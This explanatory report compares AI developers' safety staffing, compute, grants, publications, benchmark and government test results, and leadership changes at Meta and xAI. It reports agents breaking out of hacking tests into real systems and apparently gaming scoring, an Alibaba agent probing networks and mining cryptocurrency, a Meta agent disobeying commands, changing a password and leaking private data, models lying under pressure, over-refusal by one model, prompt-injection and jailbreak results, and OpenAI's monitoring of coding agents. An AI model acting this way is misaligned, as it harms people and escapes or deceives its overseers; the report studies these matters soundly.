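| Meta | 5 | September 2025 | Technical safety researchers | *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* |
| xAI | 4 | July 2025 | Three safety engineers and one product safety employee | Future of Life Institute |
| xAI | 2–3 | Most of 2025 | Team for preventing major harms | The Washington Post |
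| Z.ai | 20–30 | December 2025 | Evaluation, safety and post-training teams | Future of Life Institute |
| Z.ai | 10 or more | 2026 | Product safety team | Future of Life Institute |

The table has no estimates for Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Mistral, because neither the Glass.ai count nor the forum post covers them.

### How the definition changes the share

The share of employees who work on safety depends heavily on who counts as safety staff. Across the four companies Glass.ai examined, the share is 0.8% with a narrow definition and 3.4% with Glass.ai's broad one. The 0.8% comes from adding the narrow estimates for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI to the four people xAI reported, which gives 89 of 11,000 employees. The real figure was probably a little higher because the companies likely had fewer employees in 2025.

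A still broader definition would include content moderators, who deal with illegal or abusive material, and every engineer who protects the company's computers. If the four companies had 300 moderators and 300 security engineers whom Glass.ai left out, the total would be 973 and the share 8.8%. A company could therefore report a share ten times as high as its critics do, with both figures correct under their own definitions.

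A narrow definition of safety investment suits this report's hypothesis better. A chief executive who dismisses the risk of extinction from AI still has good reasons to employ content moderators, because illegal images lead to lawsuits and drive away advertisers. Spending on research into whether a model might deceive its developers is better evidence of a leader's beliefs, because that work often has no immediate commercial value.

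Security staff are harder to classify. Preventing the theft of a model's weights keeps a dangerous system away from terrorists and hostile governments, but it also protects the company's most valuable trade secret. A leader who is skeptical of catastrophic risk might therefore hire as many security staff as one who worries about it.

Anthropic's objection is that safety work is spread across teams. If 500 engineers on product teams each spent a fifth of their time on safety, they would do as much of it as 100 full-time specialists, but a count based on each person's primary team would include none of them. A company that integrates safety into its other work can therefore look worse than one that keeps it in a separate department. However, outsiders can't check how engineers divide their time, and almost any company could make the same claim.

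The companies' ranking also depends on the definition. In the narrow estimates, Anthropic has the most technical safety researchers, and OpenAI has half as many as Google DeepMind. Under the broad definition, OpenAI has by far the most safety staff, if Mentat's figure is right. Both rankings could be correct if OpenAI employs many people in product safety and relatively few in long-term research.

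### Computing power

Headcounts leave out chips, which may cost more than the people who use them. If each of the 119 people Glass.ai found at Anthropic costs the company $500,000 a year, the total is about $60 million a year. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. If only 1% of that was for safety work, it came to about $90 million in six months. A company with a small safety team might therefore be investing more than one with a large team, if the small team uses far more chips.

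Some of this computing is used for routine operations that don't appear in headcounts or publication lists. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it monitors its internal coding agents with one of its most capable types of reasoning model, set to maximum effort. The monitor reads each agent's full conversation history and alerts the company to actions that may go against a user's intentions or break security rules. Running it across all standard internal uses of coding agents must take considerable computing power, but OpenAI hasn't said how much.

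OpenAI also made the best-known promise about computing power for safety. In July 2023 it set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The pledge was consistent with Altman's public warnings that year.

The 20% applied only to computing power OpenAI already had in 2023, so the promise was smaller than it sounded. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would be 2.5% of the total three years later.

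Even so, OpenAI didn't keep the promise. The team's two leaders left in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team. People familiar with the team's work told Fortune that month that it had never received close to the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI rebuild its lost safety team capacity.

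This episode suggests that a leader's fear can produce a pledge without ensuring that the safety team gets the promised chips when product teams also want them. Altman was already concerned about risk, and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, led the Superalignment team. If the account given to Fortune is right, even Sutskever couldn't secure the resources the company had promised.

### Grants and help for outside researchers

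Companies disclose more about their grants than about their internal spending, partly because grants are good publicity. Adding the two together can mislead, because a grant pays for research that the company doesn't control, while an internal team can examine unreleased models and may be able to delay a launch.

In February 2026 OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute created to fund independent research. That would pay for 15 researchers for a year at the $500,000 each assumed above, although academics usually cost much less. OpenAI has also budgeted $2 million for outside research on AI and mental health, which has little to do with catastrophic risk.

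The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company, has promised far more, with an initial commitment of $25 billion to health and "AI resilience". In March 2026 it said it would invest at least the first $1 billion within a year, with resilience as a core focus. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, moved to the Foundation to lead the resilience work.

OpenAI hasn't said how much of the money will go towards preventing a catastrophe. It says resilience includes independent testing, industry standards and basic safety research, but the example it links to for standards is an institute for young people's safety with AI. If 5% of the first $1 billion went to research on catastrophic risk, that would be $50 million, nearly seven times the Alignment Project grant. The Foundation's commitment could therefore be the most important in the field or mostly pay for medical research.

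The Future of Life Institute reports that Google DeepMind has an AI Safety Research Fund that distributes between $5 million and $15 million a year to academics, nonprofits and independent researchers. But the Institute links to a third-party directory of grants for this, not to Google DeepMind itself.

Anthropic runs a four-month fellowship that pays outsiders to do safety research under its staff's supervision. It also offers researchers free use of its models, usually worth $1,000 each, and OpenAI has a similar programme. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also mentor at MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers. Most of these contributions take staff time, which grant totals don't include.

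The Institute found no safety grant programme or formal mentorship at Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. Two of the six have risk-concerned leaders. Musk could easily afford a fund the size of Google DeepMind's, so lack of money can't be why xAI doesn't have one.

Some of the six also help outside researchers by releasing model weights. Anyone can study the inner workings of an open-weight model from Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Mistral. DeepSeek has also released copies of its models saved partway through training, which researchers can use to see how a behaviour develops. Anthropic reserves deeper access to its models for "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships". A graduate student who wants to study a model's inner workings may therefore get more from DeepSeek than from Anthropic, though DeepSeek has commercial reasons to release its weights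 and doesn't have to spend anything extra on safety to do so.

### Published safety research

Published research is the easiest part of safety investment to count because companies release it voluntarily, with dates and authors. The Institute's list includes research that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or from AI systems pursuing the wrong goals. It excludes work on making models more capable, studies of factual errors, and the documents that accompany new models.

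| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI produced 114 of the 127 publications, or 90%. The five developers with concerned leaders averaged 22.8 publications, and the two with dismissive leaders averaged 4.5. The first group includes those three companies, which have at least 28 publications each, and xAI and Z.ai, which have none. Meta has published some safety research, although its leader plays down the risk.

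The totals count every publication equally, whether it took two people a month or twenty people a year. They may also omit shorter work, such as posts on the Alignment Blog that OpenAI started in December 2025 to share research in progress, or on Anthropic's similar site. The Institute itself searched for publications by xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers, and may have overlooked some, particularly any that describe safety work in different terms.

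A lack of safety publications is also stronger evidence of a lack of safety research at some companies than at others. DeepSeek is fairly open about how it builds its models, so it probably would have published safety research if it had done any. xAI and Mistral disclose much less, so they might have done research without publishing it. Reports that xAI's safety team had two to four people make this unlikely for xAI, but there is no such evidence for Mistral.

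One possible way to adjust for differences in openness is to measure safety publications as a share of each company's total publications. Finke tried this for three companies in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* He collected the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers, and had an AI model sort them into safety, capabilities and other topics. He then estimated how the share of safety work had changed over time.

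Safety's share of the output rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its work around 2023. He also said, half-jokingly, that his method accurately measured something with a dubious connection to what he wanted to know.

Finke's readers identified two serious problems. Anthropic publishes many safety posts only on its separate alignment site, which his program didn't search, so the fall in safety's share of publications may be partly an error. The Institute's count of Anthropic's safety publications nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025. Safety's share could still have fallen if Anthropic's other output grew faster, but Finke's data can't show this reliably.

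Even a perfect search of published papers would overstate how much of a company's research is about safety. Companies keep most of their work on making language models more capable secret because competitors could copy it, while they can publish safety research at little commercial cost. A company with 20 safety projects and 180 capability projects might publish all of the safety projects and 20 of the others. Half of its published research would then be about safety, although safety makes up only a tenth of its projects. If the company kept more capability work secret, the published share would rise further without any increase in safety research.

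Google DeepMind, by contrast, publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its Gemini models. That lowers safety's share of its papers even if many of the people working on Gemini do safety research. Finke also reports that safety researchers he knows there have more difficulty getting resources or permission to publish. If their experience is typical, Google DeepMind's 40 publications understate how much safety research it does compared with Anthropic.

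### Which comparisons can be made

The difference between xAI and the three leading developers is so large that almost no error in these figures would eliminate it. If The Washington Post's sources missed three-quarters of xAI's safety team, the real number would be about a dozen, still below the lowest estimate for OpenAI. Musk has warned of catastrophe for longer than Altman or Amodei, so xAI is strong evidence that a founder's belief doesn't guarantee a safety team. xAI's late start and rapid growth may explain part of the difference, but a dozen more hires would have cost very little compared with its chips.

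Meta is far richer than Anthropic, but it had an eighth as many technical safety researchers in the narrow estimates and has published a fifth as much safety research. Even if the estimate of five people at Meta missed half the team, the gap would still be wide. This comparison favours belief over company size as the explanation, although Meta's advertising business could also account for the gap.

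The evidence isn't sufficient to rank Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind by safety investment. Anthropic leads in publications and in the narrow headcount, OpenAI leads in the less reliable broad headcount, and the three companies' internal budgets and computing power for safety are unknown. These figures therefore can't show whether a company invests more in safety when its chief executive backs regulation than when its chief executive only issues warnings.

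The lower-ranked developers are even harder to compare with one another. Z.ai's "10+" is a minimum and covers only product safety, while xAI's four people did a mixture of research and product work. Z.ai's team is probably larger, but we can't tell which company has more people working on catastrophic risk. Mistral's publications are consistent with it having either two such people or twenty.

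## Safety test results and incidents by developer

If safety staff and written procedures help, developers with more of them should have safer models. The Current Harms domain of the AI Safety Index is the most direct check, because it mainly covers test results and harm that has already happened. In July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the three companies that publish the most safety research, also got the best grades in this domain. But Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got better grades than Meta, even though neither had published a safety framework.

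### The benchmark scores

The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers results from four sets of tests. HELM Safety, from Stanford University, combines five tests of how models handle violence, fraud, discrimination and similar harms. AIR-Bench gives a model 5,694 requests that break common regulations or company policies and measures how often it refuses. TrustLLM covers truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and ethics. The Center for AI Safety's dashboard averages six tests, including whether a model lies under pressure and whether attackers can take control of an AI agent (a model that acts by using software tools). Higher scores are better on all of these except the dashboard, where lower is better.

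| Developer | Model | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | Center for AI Safety (lower is better) | Current Harms grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 | B- |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 | C |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 | C |
| Z.ai | GLM 5.1 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Qwen 3.6 Max | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 | C- |
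| Meta | Muse Spark | No result | No result | No result | No result | D- |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 | D- |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 | F |
| Mistral | Large 3 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 | F |

Mistral came last on all four, and Anthropic came first on two. The order of the developers in between is less reliable. Gemini scored zero on HELM Safety's discrimination test, but its average of 0.87 excludes that score. Including it would lower the average to 0.70. Random guessing among the test's three possible answers would score about 0.33, so Gemini's zero and Mistral's 0.14 probably come from answers in the wrong format. Dropping this test for every developer raises Mistral's average to about 0.81 and lowers Z.ai's to about 0.77. Gemini's AIR-Bench average also looks wrong, because it is lower than all four category scores it averages.

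Z.ai's high AIR-Bench score may partly reflect a tendency to refuse too many requests. Its model GLM 5.1 had the lowest score, 0.46, on the HELM test that checks whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones.

Most of these tests concern everyday harms. Three of the six on the Center for AI Safety's dashboard are more relevant to catastrophic risk.

| Developer | Successful attacks on agents (%) | Hazardous virology questions answered (%) | Lying under pressure (%) |
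|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 44.5 | 42.3 | 17.1 |
| OpenAI | 41.5 | 84.0 | 9.9 |
| Google DeepMind | 68.0 | 99.5 | 53.8 |
| Z.ai | 75.8 | 98.4 | 15.8 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No result | 99.5 | 38.5 |
| DeepSeek | 90.9 | 100.0 | 32.6 |
| xAI | 90.1 | 43.9 | 48.3 |
| Mistral | 90.9 | 100.0 | 58.6 |

The Index's virology figure must be the share of questions that a model answered, because the Index averages it with scores where lower is better, even though it calls the figure a refusal rate. Experts had selected the questions as ones a model should refuse. Gemini answered nearly all of them, as did the models from DeepSeek and Mistral, although Google DeepMind produces far more safety research than either company. Grok refused more than half, despite xAI's tiny safety team. A developer can train a model to refuse a known type of question without spending much, so this result may depend more on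 what a company chooses to block than on how much it invests in safety.

Alibaba Cloud's dashboard average benefits from a missing result for attacks on agents, where every other developer outside the top three did badly. If Alibaba's Qwen model had done as badly there as DeepSeek's model, its average would be about 62, slightly worse than DeepSeek's.

### Government tests

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), runs its own tests of Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes a September 2025 comparison of three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic across 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with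 8% for the US models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. In a simulated environment, the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails and stole login details.

CAISI isn't neutral about which country has safer AI. The US Commerce Secretary presented the results as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", and the Trump administration had ordered tests of Chinese models as part of its AI policy. Still, bias in how officials describe a test is unlikely to produce a gap of 94% to 8%.

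A later evaluation doesn't show whether DeepSeek has improved. CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro in April and put its capabilities about eight months behind the leading US models, but published nothing about its safeguards. By CAISI's description, its report on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, covers only capability, adoption and censorship. An opinion piece from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, cites five CAISI reports on Chinese models as evidence of serious security weaknesses and calls the models' safeguards "consistently weak" (CNAS, 2026). However, at least two of CAISI's reports on Chinese models contain no safeguard tests.

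The results for Z.ai are more mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) tested an agent in a simulated office with made-up emails, calendars and documents, some of which contained hostile instructions. None of the publicly known attacks worked on GLM-5.2. It also held out longer than other open-weight models against attacks that CAISI tailored to it, though not as long as the closed US models.

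GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests. But it refused none of the ten tasks from CAISI that involved developing working attacks on software. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models and much more often than the US ones.

CAISI tested the US models with the outside filters that their developers provide to the public, but ran the Chinese models on its own servers without any added filters. That is a fair test of what someone who downloads GLM-5.2 gets, but Z.ai's own online service may do better. We therefore can't use the results to compare how well Z.ai trains its models with how well Anthropic or OpenAI does.

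The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has published less that helps rank the nine developers. Its main public report covers two years of tests, including tests of safeguards, but describes trends across the field, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The Institute's clearest recent result for a named developer concerns Moonshot, which is outside the sample. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's newest model in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), and the model's safeguards didn't block offensive hacking work, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

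Chinese officials have tested some of the same companies. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology evaluated two models from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba and four from Z.ai. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that the academy rated one of the 15 models a controllable risk, three low risk and nine medium risk. The other two were presumably rated worse. The academy kept most of the results anonymous, so they don't help us compare the three companies, but they do make it harder to dismiss the American findings as propaganda.

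### What a safeguard can do once the weights are public

The developer of a closed model trains it to refuse dangerous requests and also uses filters, account checks and staff who look for abuse. When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run their own copy without those filters, checks and staff, and can retrain it until it no longer refuses. The Future of Life Institute found no tamper-resistant safeguards on the open models from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral, Meta or xAI.

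CAISI says its scores understate how easily a determined person could misuse GLM-5.2, because it tested the model only against people who could send it messages but not alter it. Better training would still protect people who run the model as Z.ai released it, such as a firm whose agent reads emails from strangers, but it would do little to stop someone who wanted a weapon and had the skill to alter the model.

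The same problem limits repairs after release. One survey answer in the Index describes a tested ability to roll back a model worldwide within 12 hours, a formal emergency plan and a round-the-clock duty roster. The Index lists this answer under Alibaba Cloud, but it is probably Z.ai's, because Alibaba didn't answer the survey and reviewers praised Z.ai's incident response. These are serious procedures, but they can't affect copies of GLM that people have already downloaded.

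Open models are usually weaker than the best closed ones, which limits the damage they can do, but they are catching up quickly. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Anthropic's filters on Opus 4.6 therefore kept that level of hacking ability away from determined abusers for about four months at most, unless Anthropic's rivals also held theirs back.

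### The incidents of 2026

Among the nine developers, xAI had the worst incident clearly caused by failures in a developer's own safeguards. In January, Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised or "undressed" images an hour on X over one 24-hour period. Researchers estimated that it made about three million sexualised images in under two weeks, including around 23,000 that depicted children. xAI first blamed its users. Eleven days later it announced restrictions, but journalists found that people could still make such images in the separate Grok app and post them on X. Grok's respectable score on HELM Safety did not predict these failures.

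In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. METR, which investigated independently, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored.

That same month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests it had set up wrongly. One of the models, Mythos 5, made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

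The main cases against Meta and Google concern harm to users. A New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children, and ordered it to pay $375 million. Court filings also alleged that Zuckerberg had personally approved letting minors use romantic chatbots. Meta said the filings used selected documents to give a flawed picture. But the verdict was about Meta's platforms as a whole, and Meta had asked the judge to keep chatbots out of the trial. A father is suing Google, alleging that Gemini drove his 36-year-old son to suicide. Google said Gemini had told the man it was an AI and referred him to a crisis line many times.

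OpenAI faces similar lawsuits, and one of its failures shows that a safety team can achieve little if managers overrule it. Twelve employees reportedly flagged the ChatGPT conversations of an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, as a sign of imminent danger and recommended telling the police, but OpenAI only banned the account. Eight months later, the user killed eight people in an attack planned using a second account that OpenAI had missed. Altman apologised and promised to make it easier to refer such cases to the police.

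### Why the worried developers appear so often

The two most alarming agent incidents involved agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leaders have both warned of catastrophe. One reason is that these companies' agents are capable enough to break into a well-defended company. In CAISI's testing on a benchmark of writing software attacks, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. A Mistral agent that behaved the same way would probably not have got as far.

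They also run more of the tests in which these incidents happen, and a developer that never runs hacking tests can't lose control of an agent during one. UK AISI, a government body with no product to sell, disclosed that agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations during one of its routine hacking tests. This suggests that testing powerful agents is dangerous even for people whose only job is safety.

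Weaker models also misbehave, though developers may not find out unless they monitor them. While Alibaba researchers were training a fairly small agent called ROME, it began probing internal networks, opened a connection to an outside computer and diverted chips to mining cryptocurrency. Alibaba's firewall detected the activity before the research team did. The incident became public because the researchers described it in a paper, and the Index's reviewers thought the company had handled it properly.

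The records of DeepSeek and Mistral look cleaner partly because nobody can see the misuse. The Index's main entries for them involve weaknesses in the companies' own security. DeepSeek left a database of over a million records, including users' chats, unprotected, and 450 code repositories were stolen from Mistral. Because Anthropic monitors its customers' accounts, it caught what it said was a Chinese state-backed group using Claude to attack about thirty targets in 2025. If the group had run DeepSeek's model on its own computers, DeepSeek could not have detected the attack.

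This doesn't excuse Anthropic for setting up its own tests wrongly. A developer that expects its models to be dangerous has more reason than others to keep them away from the internet. Greater openness can't explain xAI's record either, since the images were public on X.

### How closely results follow investment

Across the eight developers with benchmark results, the number of safety publications has a rank correlation of about 0.66 with the HELM Safety score and about 0.51 with the Center for AI Safety's average. Both correlations are positive, as expected, but with only eight companies, correlations of this size could be due to chance.

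Test results correspond a little more closely to whether a developer has published a safety framework. The four tested developers with published frameworks average 45 on the Center for AI Safety's dashboard, where lower is better, and the four without average 60. Differences in model capability probably don't explain much of this gap, because the Center chose tests on which scores don't automatically improve as models become more capable. But the four developers with frameworks also all have closed flagship models and American owners, so the frameworks themselves may have had little effect on the scores.

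Google DeepMind and xAI fit the pattern worst. Google DeepMind does far more safety research than Z.ai but has a slightly worse dashboard average, partly because Gemini lies more often under pressure. xAI has almost no safety staff but has the third-best average. It still deserved its F for Current Harms, because the tests didn't cover what its image generator would produce for millions of users.

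Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud's lead over Meta is limited evidence about model safety because Meta's Muse Spark had no benchmark results. Meta's grade rested instead on matters such as privacy, military work and incidents, and reviewers singled out its record on children's safety. These are good reasons to mark Meta down, but they are little help in judging whether Muse Spark would help someone make a weapon. That would require results from the virology and agent tests used on the other developers' models.

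## Changes inside the same company

Comparing Meta in 2024 with Meta in 2026 is a better test of the effects of leaders' beliefs than comparing Anthropic with Mistral. In both years Meta was an American advertising company controlled by Mark Zuckerberg, so its country, owner and main business can't explain why its safety practices changed. If leaders with different views joined in between, their arrival is a more plausible cause.

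Following a company over time also shows the order of events, and a cause has to come before its effect. Something that stays the same can't explain a change, so if a company's safety record gets worse while its founder warns about AI as loudly as ever, the founder's beliefs didn't cause the decline.

However, some things change for every company at once. Between late 2025 and mid-2026, models became more capable, new laws arrived, and the AI Safety Index's panel changed slightly. The other developers can serve as a rough control group, because anything that affected the whole industry should have affected their scores too.

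### Meta's new AI leadership

Zuckerberg reorganised Meta's AI division in 2025 and hired Alexandr Wang to help lead it. That July he published a memo on "personal superintelligence", an AI that would act as the ultimate assistant, according to The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to pull the trigger on Meta’s AI agent*. A year earlier he had argued that open models were inherently safer than closed ones. The Future of Life Institute notes that by the time of the memo, he thought Meta would have to be careful about what it made open.

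Yann LeCun's departure came after these changes, so it can't have caused them. The reorganisation had already placed him under Wang (SiliconANGLE, *Yann LeCun’s exit highlights tensions in Meta’s shifting AI strategy*, 2025). In November 2025 he told colleagues that he would leave at the end of the year to start his own company (Bloomberg, *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup*, 2025).

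Meta's main changes in safety practice came in April 2026. It released Muse Spark after what Fortune (2026) described as a nine-month rebuild of its AI systems, and kept the model's weights private. It also published its second safety framework, which added loss of control as a risk category, and its first safety report under that framework. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* gives the evidence behind the decision to launch.

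Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta will publish a similar report with each major release, assess the risks of using its models internally and, where appropriate, send the authorities a summary. A Director of Alignment and Risk runs this process under Wang, who must give the director enough staff, money and computing power. That promise is directly about safety investment, but outsiders can't check whether Wang keeps it.

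Meta then rose from sixth to fourth in the Index, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

| Domain | Meta, December 2025 | Meta, July 2026 | xAI, December 2025 | xAI, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | D | D+ | D | D- |
| Current Harms | D+ | D- | F | F |
| Safety Frameworks | D+ | C- | D+ | D |
| Existential Safety | F | F | F | F |
| Governance | D | D+ | D | F |
| Information Sharing | D- | D+ | C | D |
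| *Overall score* | 1.10 | 1.32 | 1.17 | 0.65 |

Meta's new rank exaggerates its progress. Its old score of 1.10 would also have put it fourth in July, because xAI and Z.ai both fell below that. But Meta was the only one of the eight developers in both editions whose score rose. The other four low scorers lost an average of 0.36 points. If the July reviewers were harsher on low scorers, Meta improved more than its 0.22-point gain suggests.

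Meta's score had risen by more, from 0.65 to 1.06 between December 2024 and July 2025, before the new leadership could have changed much. Meta published its first safety framework during that period. LeCun was still chief AI scientist then, so Meta improved without replacing its best-known skeptic.

### Other explanations for Meta's improvement

A new California law explains part of what Meta published in April. SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish transparency reports and to review their frameworks at least once a year. Meta's promise to review its framework annually and update it "as appropriate" closely follows the statute's wording. The law also treats a loss of control that kills or injures someone as a critical safety incident, which gave Meta a legal reason to add that risk to its framework.

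xAI is subject to the same law, and its grades fell over the same months. This doesn't rule out a legal explanation for Meta's changes, because xAI had published its framework in August 2025 and its first annual review wasn't yet due. But the law can't explain why the two companies moved in opposite directions.

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) presents the new framework as a response to more capable models. Later tests partly support this. In its July evaluation, Meta (2026) found that Muse Spark 1.1 reached the framework's "high risk" threshold before the company added safeguards.

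Capability explains the new loss-of-control category less well. Meta concluded that the first Muse Spark lacked the autonomy to pose that risk, and it rated version 1.1 "moderate or lower" for it. Meta therefore added the category before its models came close to posing the risk. This is the best evidence that Wang's views mattered, because people who dismissed loss of control would have had little reason to add the category unless the law or outside critics pushed them.

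An incident may also have contributed to Meta's new framework. In February 2026, an AI agent took over the work computer of Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, and began deleting her emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Meta published the framework two months later, though no evidence shows that the incident influenced it.

Meta's overall score could have risen partly because the company answered the Institute's survey. Its Information Sharing grade rose from D- to D+, which added between 0.05 and 0.17 points to the overall score, depending on where the scores fell within each letter's range. That is roughly a quarter to three-quarters of the gain. The survey can account for only part of those points. The Institute also removed one of LeCun's statements from Meta's entry after he left, which may have improved the grade without any change in practice.

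The survey can't explain Meta's better Safety Frameworks grade, because reviewers based that grade mainly on a public document. They also lowered Meta's Current Harms grade, so they weren't rewarding the company in every category for cooperating.

Meta may also have been responding to the Index. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute advised the company to answer the survey, disclose more about its models, clarify who makes safety decisions and be more cautious about releasing weights. By June, Meta had taken some action on all four. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Institute, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at AI companies. He has an interest in believing this, and Meta had other reasons to make at least one of the changes, being more cautious about releasing weights. *Life After Llama*, an article on the turn away from open weights, argues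 that Muse Spark positions Meta to compete for business customers.

Meta changed its leadership and strategy before it adopted the new safety practices. Competition probably best explains the change of leadership, since Zuckerberg had watched OpenAI and Anthropic beat Meta to market for years. California law and stronger models then gave Meta reasons to document its safety work. Wang's concern about catastrophe probably influenced what went into the framework, but we can't separate his influence from the law's.

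Zuckerberg's own views seem to have changed little. In October 2026 he rejected calls for an industry-wide slowdown and said AI "can be engineered with normal guardrails", according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta Unveils Frontier Muse Wonder Model, Reclaiming Competitive Ground In AI Race*. If a leader's beliefs did improve Meta's safety practices, they were those of the person running the AI division rather than Zuckerberg's.

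### Who decided to release Muse

Meta's personal agent, also called Muse, is a better test of how much power that person has. Meta had a version it could have released by April 2026, but held it back for months because, when employees tried it, the agent occasionally disobeyed commands or led people to buy things from fraudulent websites.

Then in August a similar agent from Instinct, a 14-person start-up, began to grow popular. Three people with knowledge of the meeting told reporters that Zuckerberg called in Wang and Nat Friedman, who leads AI products, and said Muse was ready despite the risks. Two of the three said Wang and Friedman knew about recent safety problems, including a test in which Muse changed a user's password without permission. Meta released Muse on September 8.

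Meta disputes that pressure from Instinct drove the decision, and points out that it had delayed Muse for several months to get it right. Both accounts could be largely true. Meta did give up months of possible sales and publicity, but if the three people are right, it was willing to do so only until a competitor looked likely to win the market.

This is weaker evidence about catastrophic risk than about Zuckerberg's authority. The known problems with Muse concerned privacy and money, and a chief executive who thinks extinction is science fiction still doesn't want his product to help fraudsters. Wang may not have objected to the launch, either. The Indian Express reported only that he knew about the concerns.

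Muse has since given a user's address to a seller on Facebook Marketplace without permission and read another user's private text messages. In November, employees raised concerns that it could be mixing up conversations from different accounts and exposing private data, according to Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026).

Meta has kept some of its new safety practices. When it launched its Muse Wonder models in October, it published an assessment of the risks from hacking, chemical and biological misuse, and loss of control. It couldn't rule out that, without safeguards, the models would reach its high-risk threshold for chemical and biological misuse, but it judged the risk moderate or lower with them. However, Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) reported that the full report, with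 additional safety evaluations, was still to come. For Muse Spark in April, Meta had presented its safety report on launch day.

### xAI's decline and the departures

In 2026, Elon Musk was still warning in court about AI while xAI's grades fell. Since his stated belief stayed the same, it can't explain the decline.

The company had only a handful of safety staff in 2025, but it still came fourth that December, when it had recently published a framework and answered the survey. In July the Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, but given the small staff in 2025, this weakness is probably not new.

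Much else changed at xAI in early 2026. In January, Grok produced huge numbers of sexualised images. In February, Musk merged the company with SpaceX, and co-founders Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba announced their departures within about a day of each other. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Ba had led research and safety. *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (Field, 2026) reports that only half of the 12 original co-founders were left.

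*Is safety is ‘dead’ at xAI?* (Ha, 2026) reports that at least 11 engineers also said they were leaving around that time. One former employee said Musk was "actively" trying to make Grok "more unhinged".

The departures continued after February. Wayt's *The SpaceXAI Exodus* counts more than 50 Grok researchers and engineers who have left since the SpaceX deal. The total includes layoffs and firings, so it isn't a count of protest resignations. Wu and Ba both spoke warmly of their time at the company, and Ba thanked Musk by name.

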